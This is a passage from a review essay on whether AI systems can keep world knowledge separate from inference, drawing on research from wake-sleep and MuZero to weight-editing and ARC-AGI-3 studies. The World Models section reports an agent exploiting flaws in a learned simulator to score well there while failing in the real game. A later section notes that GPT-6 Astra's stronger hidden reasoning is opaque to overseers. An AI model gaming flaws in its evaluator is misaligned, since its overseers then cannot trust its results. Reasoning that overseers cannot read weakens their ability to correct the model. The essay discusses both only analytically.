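With few lists, the networks behaved like the first strategy. Beyond a threshold number of lists, they behaved like ridge regression and could solve problems with lists that had never appeared in training. Surprisingly, the first strategy was still the best one for the training data, so the networks became general by departing from the exact Bayesian answer for the training problems. A low training loss alone therefore can't show whether an engine will be general.

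The threshold is specific to that task and set-up. Mohammadpour and Franke found partial transfer with only three domains, but they withheld one kind of question from training in a domain the network had otherwise practised. To build an engine that accepts new rules, developers have to vary the rules during training and then test it on rules it hasn't seen. Millions of games under a single set of rules, as in AlphaZero's training, provide many positions but no practice in adapting to different rules.

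## Systems that learn the world model and the inference procedure together

The chess and coin networks trained on rules people had written down. When a system has to learn the rules from observations, it needs both the world model and the inference procedure of Bengio's proposal at once, and neither is easy to train without the other. Most of the systems below keep the two in separate networks or files, but each still affects what the other learns.

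### Why each part needs the other

Suppose a learner has years of records of whether a lawn was wet, but no records of the rain or the sprinkler, which are latent variables. To estimate how often the sprinkler alone wets the grass, the learner must infer from the lawn records on which days only the sprinkler ran. That inference requires the same numbers the learner is trying to estimate. Bengio and Hu therefore propose learning the world model and the inference engine simultaneously, so that the engine helps train the model as well as answer questions.

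*The "Wake-Sleep" Algorithm for Unsupervised Neural Networks* (Hinton, Dayan and colleagues, 1995) deals with this circularity by training two networks in alternation. The generative network goes from causes to observations, and the recognition network goes from observations back to causes. In the wake phase, the recognition network infers the causes of a real observation, and training adjusts the generative network to make that combination of causes and observation more probable. In the sleep phase, the generative network produces imaginary causes and observations, and the recognition network learns to recover the causes.

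The sleep phase is the same idea as training an engine on simulated worlds. A perfect world model would supply unlimited correct training data, as *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) points out. Early in training, the world model is far from perfect, so the recognition network trains on simulated observations that look little like real ones. *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow* (2018) found that this mismatch was the most damaging source of error in most of its experiments.

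### How a weak inference network damages a correct world model

Errors also spread in the other direction. Suppose the generative network already has the correct six numbers for the lawn. Wake-sleep's recognition network usually treats the causes in a layer as independent given the observation. After enough sleep training, it learns that on a wet day the probability is 0.74 that it rained and 0.34 that the sprinkler ran. Both numbers are correct, but the network samples the two causes separately. It therefore samples neither cause on about 17% of wet days (0.26 × 0.66), which is impossible in this garden.

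The wake phase then treats these guesses as facts. If it refits the chances of wet grass completely, they change as follows.

| Case | Correct chance of wet grass | Chance after one wake phase |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rain only | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sprinkler only | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.06 |

The new world model even fits the records worse, since it puts the overall chance of wet grass at 0.263 instead of 0.246. The next sleep phase will train the recognition network on lawns that get wet for no reason. *Flexible and accurate inference and learning for deep generative models* (2018) explains that, in general, a limited recognition network biases the world model and may prevent training from converging. Expectation-maximization, an older method, also alternates between inferring causes and refitting the model. With exact inference, it can never make the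 fit worse, but wake-sleep has no such guarantee.

Jörg Bornschein and Bengio proposed a remedy in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (2014). For each observation x, the method draws several guesses h from the recognition network and weights each in proportion to p(x, h) / q(h | x), where p comes from the world model and q from the recognition network. In the example, "neither" gets a weight of zero on a wet day because the world model gives that combination zero probability. With enough guesses, the weighted sample approaches the correct posterior. Drawing more guesses takes more computation per observation, so amortization saves less.

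Without such a remedy, the damaged world model would still give wrong answers when connected to a perfect inference engine, because the old engine's limits are now part of the recorded knowledge.

### GFlowNets as the inference half

The recognition network failed because it couldn't represent the link between rain and sprinkler. A GFlowNet, which builds an object step by step, can make each choice depend on the earlier ones. Bengio's group has tested this on several problems.

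In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022), Tristan Deleu and colleagues trained a generative flow network to build causal graphs one arrow at a time, producing each graph with probability proportional to how well it accounts for a dataset. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs, few enough to compute the exact posterior, and the network's probabilities for individual arrows closely matched it. With 20 variables there are about 2 × 10^72 graphs, so they instead compared the network's samples with the graph that had generated the data. They reported that the network compared favourably with standard sampling and variational methods. They also tested it on real measurements of 11 proteins in human cells.

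This is progress on inferring a world model, but the set-up avoids much of the circularity. It uses types of causal relation for which a formula gives each graph's score without further inference. Each network also learned the posterior for only one dataset, so new data would require more training.

In *GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models* (2023), Edward Hu and colleagues trained a world model together with a GFlowNet that performs inference. One task was to learn a grammar from sentences without being told how they divide into phrases. The grammar is the world model, and the latent variable is each sentence's tree of phrases. For simple grammars, an exact algorithm can add up the probabilities of all possible trees. Hu and colleagues used the GFlowNet to train a richer grammar, to which that algorithm doesn't apply. Every change to the grammar changed what the GFlowNet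 had to learn, so they updated the grammar only when the GFlowNet's loss was low enough. They also trained the GFlowNet on sentences generated by the grammar, as in a sleep phase.

*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2024), also led by Hu, applied the method to chains of thought. If X is a question and Y its answer, the latent variable Z is the reasoning that connects them, and the target is

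P(Z | X, Y) ∝ P(X, Z, Y)

where an existing language model supplies the probability on the right. The researchers trained a copy of the model to produce chains of reasoning with these probabilities. In one test, a model with 6 billion weights had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. With ten labelled examples, the method combined with ordinary fine-tuning was about 11 percentage points more accurate than fine-tuning alone. With fifty examples, the advantage had almost disappeared.

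In this last experiment, the world model and the inference engine are hardly separate, because the engine starts as a copy of the world model, including all its facts, and training then adjusts it. All three experiments stay within the limits acknowledged in the 2025 plan: short theories in narrow domains.

### What MuZero's model leaves out

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learned its world model at a much larger scale. DeepMind's *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record on 57 Atari video games. MuZero's search uses a network instead of the rules that AlphaZero's search relies on. The network takes an internal state (a list of numbers) and a move and returns the next internal state.

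Nothing in training requires these states to describe the board or the screen. Starting from a real position, the program applies the moves that were actually played, usually five of them, and at each step compares three predictions with their targets:

loss = sum over steps of (error in the reward + error in the expected result + error in the move probabilities)

The model therefore has to keep only the information that affects those predictions. In a game with a red key and a blue key, each worth one point and otherwise identical, it could use the same internal state for both. That would be harmless until the designers made the blue key worth five points. No one could then correct the model by editing a number, because it would have no record of which key is which.

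Researchers call such a model "value-equivalent". It gives the right values for a certain set of policies (ways of choosing actions), even if it gets other things wrong. Christopher Grimm and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 and showed that fewer models qualify as the set of policies and values grows, and that only the true model qualifies when the set is rich enough. The amount of the world that a value-equivalent model has to capture therefore depends on how many uses it has to serve.

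MuZero trains on a narrow set of games, those played by its own current policy. In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023), Jinke He and colleagues found that the model was poor at evaluating policies that weren't used in its training games, which limited how much planning could improve on the existing policy. MuZero still plays well, partly because its search favours moves that its policy network rates highly, and the model is more accurate for those moves.

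MuZero's dynamics network and its search program are distinct components, but the training objective entangles them. An engineer could easily connect the network to another planner, but that planner might search moves that MuZero's own policy would never make, and the network's predictions for those moves would be unreliable.

### Planners find the errors in a model

A planner makes a model's errors worse than their average size suggests, because it favors plans that the model overestimates. Suppose a program compares 100 plans that would each earn 10 points, and the model's estimates have independent errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 2. The program picks the plan with the highest estimate, which will on average be about 15. If it searches 10,000 such plans, the highest estimate will average about 17.7, though the chosen plan would still earn only 10.

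In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber recorded random play in a video game whose player has to dodge fireballs, trained a network to imitate the game, and then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. In one version, the player learned to move in ways that kept the imitation's monsters from shooting. It survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the imitation, where the maximum was 2,100, but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player that moved at random.

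Making the imitation more random helped, because the player could no longer reliably exploit any one flaw. At the best setting, the player lasted 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. Averaging over several models helps for a similar reason. In the example with 100 plans, averaging five models with independent errors would reduce the overestimate of the winning plan from about 5 points to 2.2. This supports Bengio's preference for averaging over theories, except where models trained on the same data share their errors.

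MuZero's bias towards familiar moves also helps protect it against errors in its world model, but makes it less likely to discover a better strategy that is very different from its current one. In each case, whether a world model is good enough depends on the inference procedure that uses it, so a model that is safe for comparing two plans can be useless for searching through thousands.

### Laws written by a language model

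A world model can also be a program. People can read it and test it against past observations, and an ordinary planner can run it. Since about 2024, researchers have used large language models to write such programs from records of gameplay.

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents OneLife, a system that learns from a single episode of a survival game based on Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft. A language model plays the episode without a reward, under instructions to discover as many of the game's rules as it can. The system then compares the game's state before and after each step. For each change, a language model writes a "law", a short piece of Python that specifies when something happens and its effect. Many of these laws are wrong, and some contradict each other.

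A separate algorithm, with no language model in it, decides how much to trust each law. The probability that some quantity takes the value v, given state s and action a, is

P(v | s, a) ∝ product over the relevant laws i of φᵢ(v | s, a)^θᵢ

where φᵢ is the probability that law i assigns and θᵢ is its weight. If the only relevant law says a zombie moves left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, a weight of 1 keeps those figures, a weight of 0.5 softens them to 0.67 and 0.33, and a weight of 0 ignores the law. The algorithm chooses the weights that make the recorded episode most probable, adjusting a law's weight only from events to which the law applies.

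In the main test, the model had to pick the true next state from a list of 7 to 11 candidates. Every other candidate broke a rule of the game.

| Method of weighting the laws | True state ranked first |
|---|---|
| OneLife | 18.7% |
| No learned weights | 13.0% |
| The method of PoE-World, an earlier system | 10.8% |

The weighting helps, and OneLife did better than PoE-World's method in 16 of 23 scenarios. But a random guess would be right 9% to 14% of the time, so one episode taught the system only part of the game. The researchers also tested planning by simulating a good plan and a bad one in each of three situations. The model scored the good plan higher every time, although it understated the difference in a fight with zombies, where it gave the plans 2.03 and 1.67 and the real game gave 2.0 and 1.0. The researchers wrote the plans themselves, so the test did not include a planner that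 could exploit the model's errors.

One of the laws that Khan and colleagues print restores a player's health up to a maximum of 20. The maximum is 9 in Crafter but 20 in Minecraft, so the language model may well have taken the number from its training data. Because the world model is readable, anyone who notices the error can change the number, and every later prediction will use the new one. OneLife's knowledge is therefore separate from its inference in that the two don't share weights, but they do share training data, because the language model that proposes the laws learned from text about many similar games.

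### OPINE-World and Tycho on unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small computer games that come without instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has to work out what the actions do and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures intelligence by the number of actions a player needs in a game it has never seen. If people typically need *h* actions for a level and a system needs *a* actions, the system scores 100 × (*h* / *a*)² for that level, up to 115. A system that takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25. Later levels count for more, and a game's total can't exceed 100.

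*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) has Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, write a program for each game while playing it. The program identifies the objects on the screen, predicts the effect of each action, and recognises the goal. The system checks the program against every recorded step, and the language model repairs it if a prediction is wrong. Once the program matches the record, a planner uses it to search for a way to win. If the plan fails in the real game, the failure becomes a new example for the next repair. The planner's tendency to find errors in the program therefore helps improve it. This works because a mistake in these games wastes only some actions, whereas a mistake in a hospital or power station would do much more harm.

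OPINE-World also keeps statistics on what it hasn't yet understood. It counts the effects e that follow an action on a type of object in a given context, and estimates the chance of each as

(1 + number of times e occurred) / (number of possible effects + number of trials)

Suppose pushing a block moved it in three of four attempts. With two possible effects, the estimated probabilities are 4/6 that a push moves the block and 2/6 that it doesn't. The games contain no chance, so mixed results mean that the program leaves out a relevant factor, such as the block's colour. The system then looks for a distinction that would explain the difference and has the player test the cases that remain unclear.

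On the 25 public games, OPINE-World scored 78.4 and completed 20 games. Without the statistics it scored 58.2 and completed 12, often failing because it repeated familiar actions and never found a mechanism it needed. The study also compared ways of organising the program. Requiring separate rules for each object type gave the worst predictions, because many effects involve several objects at once. This is slight evidence that a world model may not divide neatly into reusable pieces.

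Courtis and colleagues report that Opus 4.8 by itself scores 1.5, but a better-controlled comparison suggests that much of the gain from 1.5 to 78.4 came from something other than world models. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) ran the same language model on the same 25 games under four conditions, one run each. In all four, the model had a searchable record of past moves, a place for notes and the ability to run Python.

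| Condition | Score | Predictions of the next screen that were right |
|---|---|---|
| No world model required | 79.1 | – |
| The player writes and edits a world model | 85.4 | 13.9% |
| The player can ask a second agent to build one | 88.5 | 16.2% |
| The program calls that agent whenever a prediction fails | 83.1 | 88.1% |

The language model did about as well as OPINE-World even without an explicit world model, though it could still write small helper programs and so may have built partial models. Letting it request an explicit world model added 9.4 points at almost the same cost. That gain doesn't depend on a single game, but with one run per condition it is hard to tell how much of it is luck.

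The most accurate world models didn't produce the best play. Automatic repair used eight times as many calls to the model-building agent, and in five games the player used up its allowance of language-model calls. A world model can also predict the screen correctly without identifying the goal. In the best condition, over 10,354 moves, the second agent made only 68 direct recommendations, and the player followed 35 of them exactly. The language model, rather than the planner, is evidently doing most of the inference in such a system. The written world model may help mainly by making the language model state and test its ideas about the rules.

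### General models on the same benchmark

Tycho scored 100 on the public games with the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tests models on unpublished games and with much less supporting software. In those tests, GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8% (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*) until Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July 2026 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

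The gap between 30 and 100 doesn't measure how much Tycho's world models contribute, because the games differ and developers can study the public ones (Lehmann and colleagues used five of them while building their system). Other published scores on the public games are harder still to compare, even with the same scoring formula, because some teams rerun games and keep the better attempt. A fair test would run one language model on unpublished games with and without a separate world model, using the same tools and budget.

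In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better on the unpublished games, and it had no separate system to build its world models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With software that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9%, and at the highest reasoning setting it needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels.

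Astra's notes contained something much like the programs in OPINE-World. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, listing where the objects were, what the controls did and which steps remained in a plan. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote its own simulators and search programs. A single network that merges knowledge and inference can therefore write down a separate world model when a task needs one. Astra's weights don't change during a game, so anything it learns about the game is in its notes or its stored reasoning, and the network acts as a general engine that reads them.

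This separation may give people only a limited way to correct the system. Someone could read Astra's notes and change a rule in them, but the hidden reasoning is opaque even to ARC Prize, and the version that relied on it scored higher.

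## Where trained language models keep facts and reasoning

The notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote during a game were separate from its weights, but what a language model learns in training is all stored in its weights. Facts and reasoning might still be partly separate there. Researchers have looked for such a separation by editing weights, tracing answers back to training documents, and changing the facts in a question while keeping its logic the same.

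### Removing the weights that recite text

If only a few training examples depend on some part of a network, removing that part should worsen the network's performance on those examples and little else. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues used this idea in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) to find memorised text in OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights and public training data.

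They measure the curvature of the loss. In a trained network, moving the weights a small distance d in some direction raises the loss by roughly ½ × c × d², where c is the curvature in that direction. The loss on a passage the model has memorised word for word is often very sensitive to movement in a few directions, but these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single passage and 0 for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The average curvature is 0.1 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Over a large sample of text, average curvature is therefore lower in the directions used for memorised passages than in the directions that many passages share.

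Computing every curvature exactly is impractical at this size, so Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation on about 20 million tokens. The approximation splits a weight matrix into components, each linking one pattern in the layer's input to one pattern in its output, and estimates the curvature of each. In three layers of the model, they kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero.

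The edit reduced the share of memorised training passages that the model completed correctly from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, which has to train on examples of what to forget, reduced it only to 60%. The model's other abilities declined much less.

| Task | Share of the original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
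| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Comparing two kinds of factual question helps test whether knowledge and inference are entangled through shared weights. If they were separate, removing the model's stored facts would leave it able to answer questions using facts supplied to it, but not questions that depend on memory. The edited model can still use supplied facts, but it also keeps most of its accuracy on questions it has to answer from memory.

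The model lost mostly rare facts. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points or not at all, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value. A fact that appears in many contexts seems to share weights with much else the model has learned, so this method can't remove the fact without removing that too.

Surprisingly, the edit also impaired arithmetic, which most people would count as reasoning. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly worked out flocks of 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of hard mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions from the same benchmark stayed at about 26%. Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. A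 model of this size may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. If it memorised them, much of its arithmetic is knowledge that a calculator could replace without loss. If it calculates them, the edit removed some inference along with the facts, and low curvature picks out rarely used weights whether they store facts or carry out inference.

The small gains in logic also warrant caution. In a printed example, the edited model correctly evaluates a logical expression that the original got wrong. But along the way it wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true, and a second change happens to cancel the error.

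The boundary in the weights is also a matter of degree. At one layer, the low-curvature half of the components responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text. The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and it works only in bulk, so it cannot correct a single fact such as a chief executive's name. The original model was also weak at some of the tasks that survived the edit. It answered only 26% of the computer science questions correctly, so there was little ability for the edit to remove.

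### How many bits a weight can store

Another way to study facts in weights is to measure how much space they take up. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained networks on biographies of invented people. A program chose details such as birth date and employer at random, so the researchers could calculate exactly how many bits of information the biographies contained. They then used each network's errors to work out how many of those bits it had stored. The networks stored at most about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per weight when each appeared 100 times.

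John Morris and colleagues, in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), trained networks on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a network can predict them only by storing them. As they added more strings, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. This figure measures something different from the figure for biographies, because a network has to organise the facts in a biography so that it can retrieve them from a name, but it can store a random string unchanged.

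At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits. A birth year with 128 equally likely values takes 7 bits, so the model could store two billion birth years, ignoring the space needed for names. Moving a billion of these birth years out of a full network could free 3.5 billion weights. This gives some support to Karpathy's idea of a small reasoning core.

However, both experiments gave the networks little to do except memorise, so they show the most a network can store, but not how an ordinary language model divides its weights or how many it needs for reasoning. Merullo and colleagues' components differ in degree, which suggests that a weight that helps to store a birth year may also take part in a calculation.

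### Which documents an answer depends on

Facts and reasoning could share weights and still come from different training documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion weights. They used 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics: two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations.

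The direct way to measure a document's effect would be to train the model again without it, which nobody can do for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues instead estimated the effect with a formula from statistics,

influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

where f is the log-probability of the model's answer and L(x) is the loss on the document. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in weight space in which a quantity rises fastest, and H is the matrix of curvatures, approximated in much the same way as in the editing experiment. A document has a high influence if giving it more weight in training would have moved the network's weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely. They computed this for 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, sampled from throughout the models' training data.

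A document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually had a similar influence on the answers to other slope questions with different numbers. The factual questions mostly showed no such link, so each depended on its own set of documents. For each question, the researchers then used a larger language model to search the 500 most influential documents for the answer, and they checked what it found by hand.

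| | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions whose answer appeared there | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions whose answer appeared there | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample contained documents with the answer to one of the steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but these weren't among the most influential. The influential documents for reasoning questions more often showed a method. For all 20 slope questions, the top 100 documents for the larger model included code or a formula for calculating a slope. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected by chance.

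This is fairly good evidence that the models had learned a method for calculating slopes rather than a set of solved examples. It is relevant to entanglement through shared training data because it suggests that someone could partly separate the documents that teach reasoning from those that teach facts. But the reasoning documents also contain facts, and the study doesn't test whether a model trained only on them would reason as well.

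The sample is also the study's main weakness. It covers a small part of the training data, so the models might rely on rare solved examples that it missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for calculations this simple, since the documents they found were clearly relevant. For the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning questions than for factual ones, which fits their account less well. The estimates leave out both the attention layers, which earlier research has linked to some kinds of reasoning, and the later training that taught the models to follow instructions. Finding a slope is also much simpler than the problems that current models solve.

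Training models on purpose-made data is a more direct test than sorting documents afterwards. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trains models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms before they see ordinary text. It reports that this improves what they later learn from language, code and mathematics, and it calls the underlying problem "knowledge-reasoning entanglement". The earlier *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that particular kinds of such data improve particular skills. These models start learning to reason without facts, but they then train on ordinary text, where they learn facts and reasoning from the same sentences.

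### The same reasoning with invented names

A reader who reasons only from the text should answer questions equally well whether the text is about Toyota or a company that doesn't exist. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on this. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and prepared 12 questions about each. For every article, they generated ten fictitious versions with new people, places, dates and quantities. Rules written for each article kept the versions consistent. For example, if nine injured and five dead make fourteen casualties, the replacement numbers also have to add up. The steps needed to answer each question stayed the same.

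On reasoning questions whose correct answer changed with the replacements, all nine models became less accurate, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Accuracy fell most, by up to 15.7 points, on questions that needed an inference other than arithmetic or working with dates. Across all the questions, the accuracy of the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so it made almost 1.8 times as many errors on the fictitious articles.

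The models very rarely gave the real answer from memory instead of using the fictitious text. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers on the reasoning questions matched the answer for the real article. The share remained about as low when Tighidet and colleagues kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, although the names could have prompted the models to recall the real figures. Memory might still have helped with the real articles, for instance by helping a model detect an error in a date it had calculated. That would raise its score on real articles without leading it to give real answers about the fictitious ones.

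It is also unclear how much of the fall is due to reasoning. The benchmark includes questions whose answers the model only has to find in the text. When the answer changed, average accuracy across the nine models fell by 5.5 points on these questions and by 7.2 points on the reasoning questions. Much of the fall may therefore come from difficulty handling unfamiliar names and numbers. But unfamiliar surrounding text can't be the whole explanation. When the correct answer was the same in the real and fictitious versions, only three of the nine models did significantly worse on reasoning, even though the surrounding text was just as unfamiliar.

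More reasoning didn't remove the gap between scores on real and fictitious articles. A version of OLMo-3 that writes out its reasoning scored 15.0 points higher on real articles than a version that doesn't, and 12.6 points higher on fictitious ones. GPT-OSS-20B, which has adjustable reasoning effort, had a gap of 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at medium and high, but the differences between settings were within the range of chance.

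These results concern entanglement in the procedure, since the same steps worked less well on unfamiliar content. This dependence on familiar content is fairly small. The two strongest models still answered more than 90% of the questions about things that don't exist, so most of their inference carried over to content they couldn't have learned. Tighidet and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't identify what inside the models causes the dependence.

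### Reasoning as a way to reach facts

In MemoReason, what a model already knows affects how well it reasons. How a model reasons also affects which facts it can produce. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) showed this with three models whose step-by-step reasoning users can switch on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Switching reasoning on doesn't change the weights, so the stored facts are the same either way.

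The questions were about single facts, such as the year an inventor entered a hall of fame, and the models couldn't use a search engine. Reasoning helped every model on both sets of questions, even though most of the questions have nothing to work out. Gekhman and colleagues mainly measured how often at least one of up to 100 attempts was right, and in some cases reasoning nearly doubled this. Varied guessing can raise this measure, especially when the answer is a year, but reasoning also improved accuracy on a single attempt. Reasoning helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from breaking problems into parts.

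Part of the gain came from extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered, not just the switch to reasoning mode. Real reasoning averaged 27.9% and 56.9% in a related analysis, which suggests that filler provides most of the benefit on a single attempt. Over many attempts, filler did clearly worse than real reasoning, and adding more of it beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

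The rest of the gain came from recalling related facts. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, it gave a wrong name. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the right one. Gekhman and colleagues then took such facts from the reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The list of the first nine kings was enough for it to name the tenth, but meaningless text of the same length was not. Across the questions, such short lists of facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

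When a model reaches facts this way, a false fact in its reasoning can also make the final answer wrong. On one set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

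So there is no simple list of the facts a language model contains, because which facts it can produce depends on the inference procedure. Some of the facts that OLMo-2 lost after weight editing may still be in its weights, even though it can no longer recall them directly. One way to check would be to let the edited model reason before it answers. This dependence on inference also makes facts hard to correct, since a model whose direct answer has been changed may still reach the old one through a longer chain of thought. A database can return the tenth king without first listing the other nine, which is one reason to build models with external stores.

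### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

LawZero expects its Predictor to learn a model of the world because it believes accurate prediction requires one. An experiment with planets shows that very accurate prediction may require less of a world model than people assume. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is an exact match).

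The researchers then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, by which the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Instead of looking inside the network, they trained it further on examples of the force and observed how it generalised. A network that already represented masses and distances in a usable way should need only a few examples. This one predicted the forces badly. When they searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

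Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal ones. When the researchers trained them further to output the board position, the networks often produced boards that had some pieces wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. Like MuZero's internal states, the networks' representations kept what the training target required and could leave out the rest.

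*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with the planets to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, like a word, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were close together. Even after 20 billion tokens, it had learned only roughly which intervals were near each other, and it couldn't calculate a force without accurate distances.

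Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then built up from one prediction to the next and could send a planet into the sun, but adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. Their networks still didn't represent forces precisely until they made one more change, to the number of past positions that a network could use. In Newton's mechanics, two are enough. For a short interval Δt,

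next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is. The researchers tested what each network represented by trying to read off various quantities from its internal values, and measured the accuracy by R².

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

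Given 100 past positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it, as Kepler did. When it has only two positions, it can't fit an ellipse that way and calculates the force instead.

The reply shows that the original failure wasn't inevitable for this kind of network, but it is weaker evidence that networks will find such laws by themselves. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. Networks that used more positions made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipses. The task was also easier than Vafa and colleagues' because all the planets orbit a sun of the same mass, so the network never has to learn how the force depends on mass. Vafa and colleagues also measured something different, whether a network generalises correctly from a few examples of a new task. Being able to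 read a force from a network's internal values doesn't show that it would.

These experiments bear on entanglement in the procedure. For one planet and one sun, an elliptical orbit is a consequence of Newton's law worked out in advance, much like a compiled knowledge base. It is useful for answering one kind of question, and a network that relies on it is a specialised engine. If a second heavy body entered the system, the law of gravity would still hold, but the path would no longer be an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces would handle such changes better, but they haven't tested this.

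## Language models pretrained with facts stored outside the main network

The easiest way to give a language model an outside store of facts is to connect one after pretraining. But the facts the model learned in pretraining stay in its weights, and the model uses those to answer if someone empties the store.

Two earlier methods store facts outside the main network. The kNN (nearest-neighbour) language model, from 2019, stores a numerical summary of every context in a body of text, along with the token that came next. To predict a new token, it finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one and mixes the tokens that followed them into the network's own prediction. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), from 2020, searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

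*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary model with 360 million weights on the TriviaQA quiz. The model answered 42.5% of the questions when it received passages from Wikipedia, and 18.6% without them, using facts stored in its weights. To keep such facts out of the weights, developers have to prevent the network from learning them during training.

### Leaving facts out of the training loss

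Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to do this with a design that researchers now call the limited memory language model. It changes ordinary pretraining as follows:

1. A language model marks the facts in the training text. GPT-4o annotated 1,000 documents, a second model filtered out bad annotations, and a third learned from the rest and annotated about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.
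2. A program moves each fact to a database as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. Wikipedia gave 54.6 million of these.
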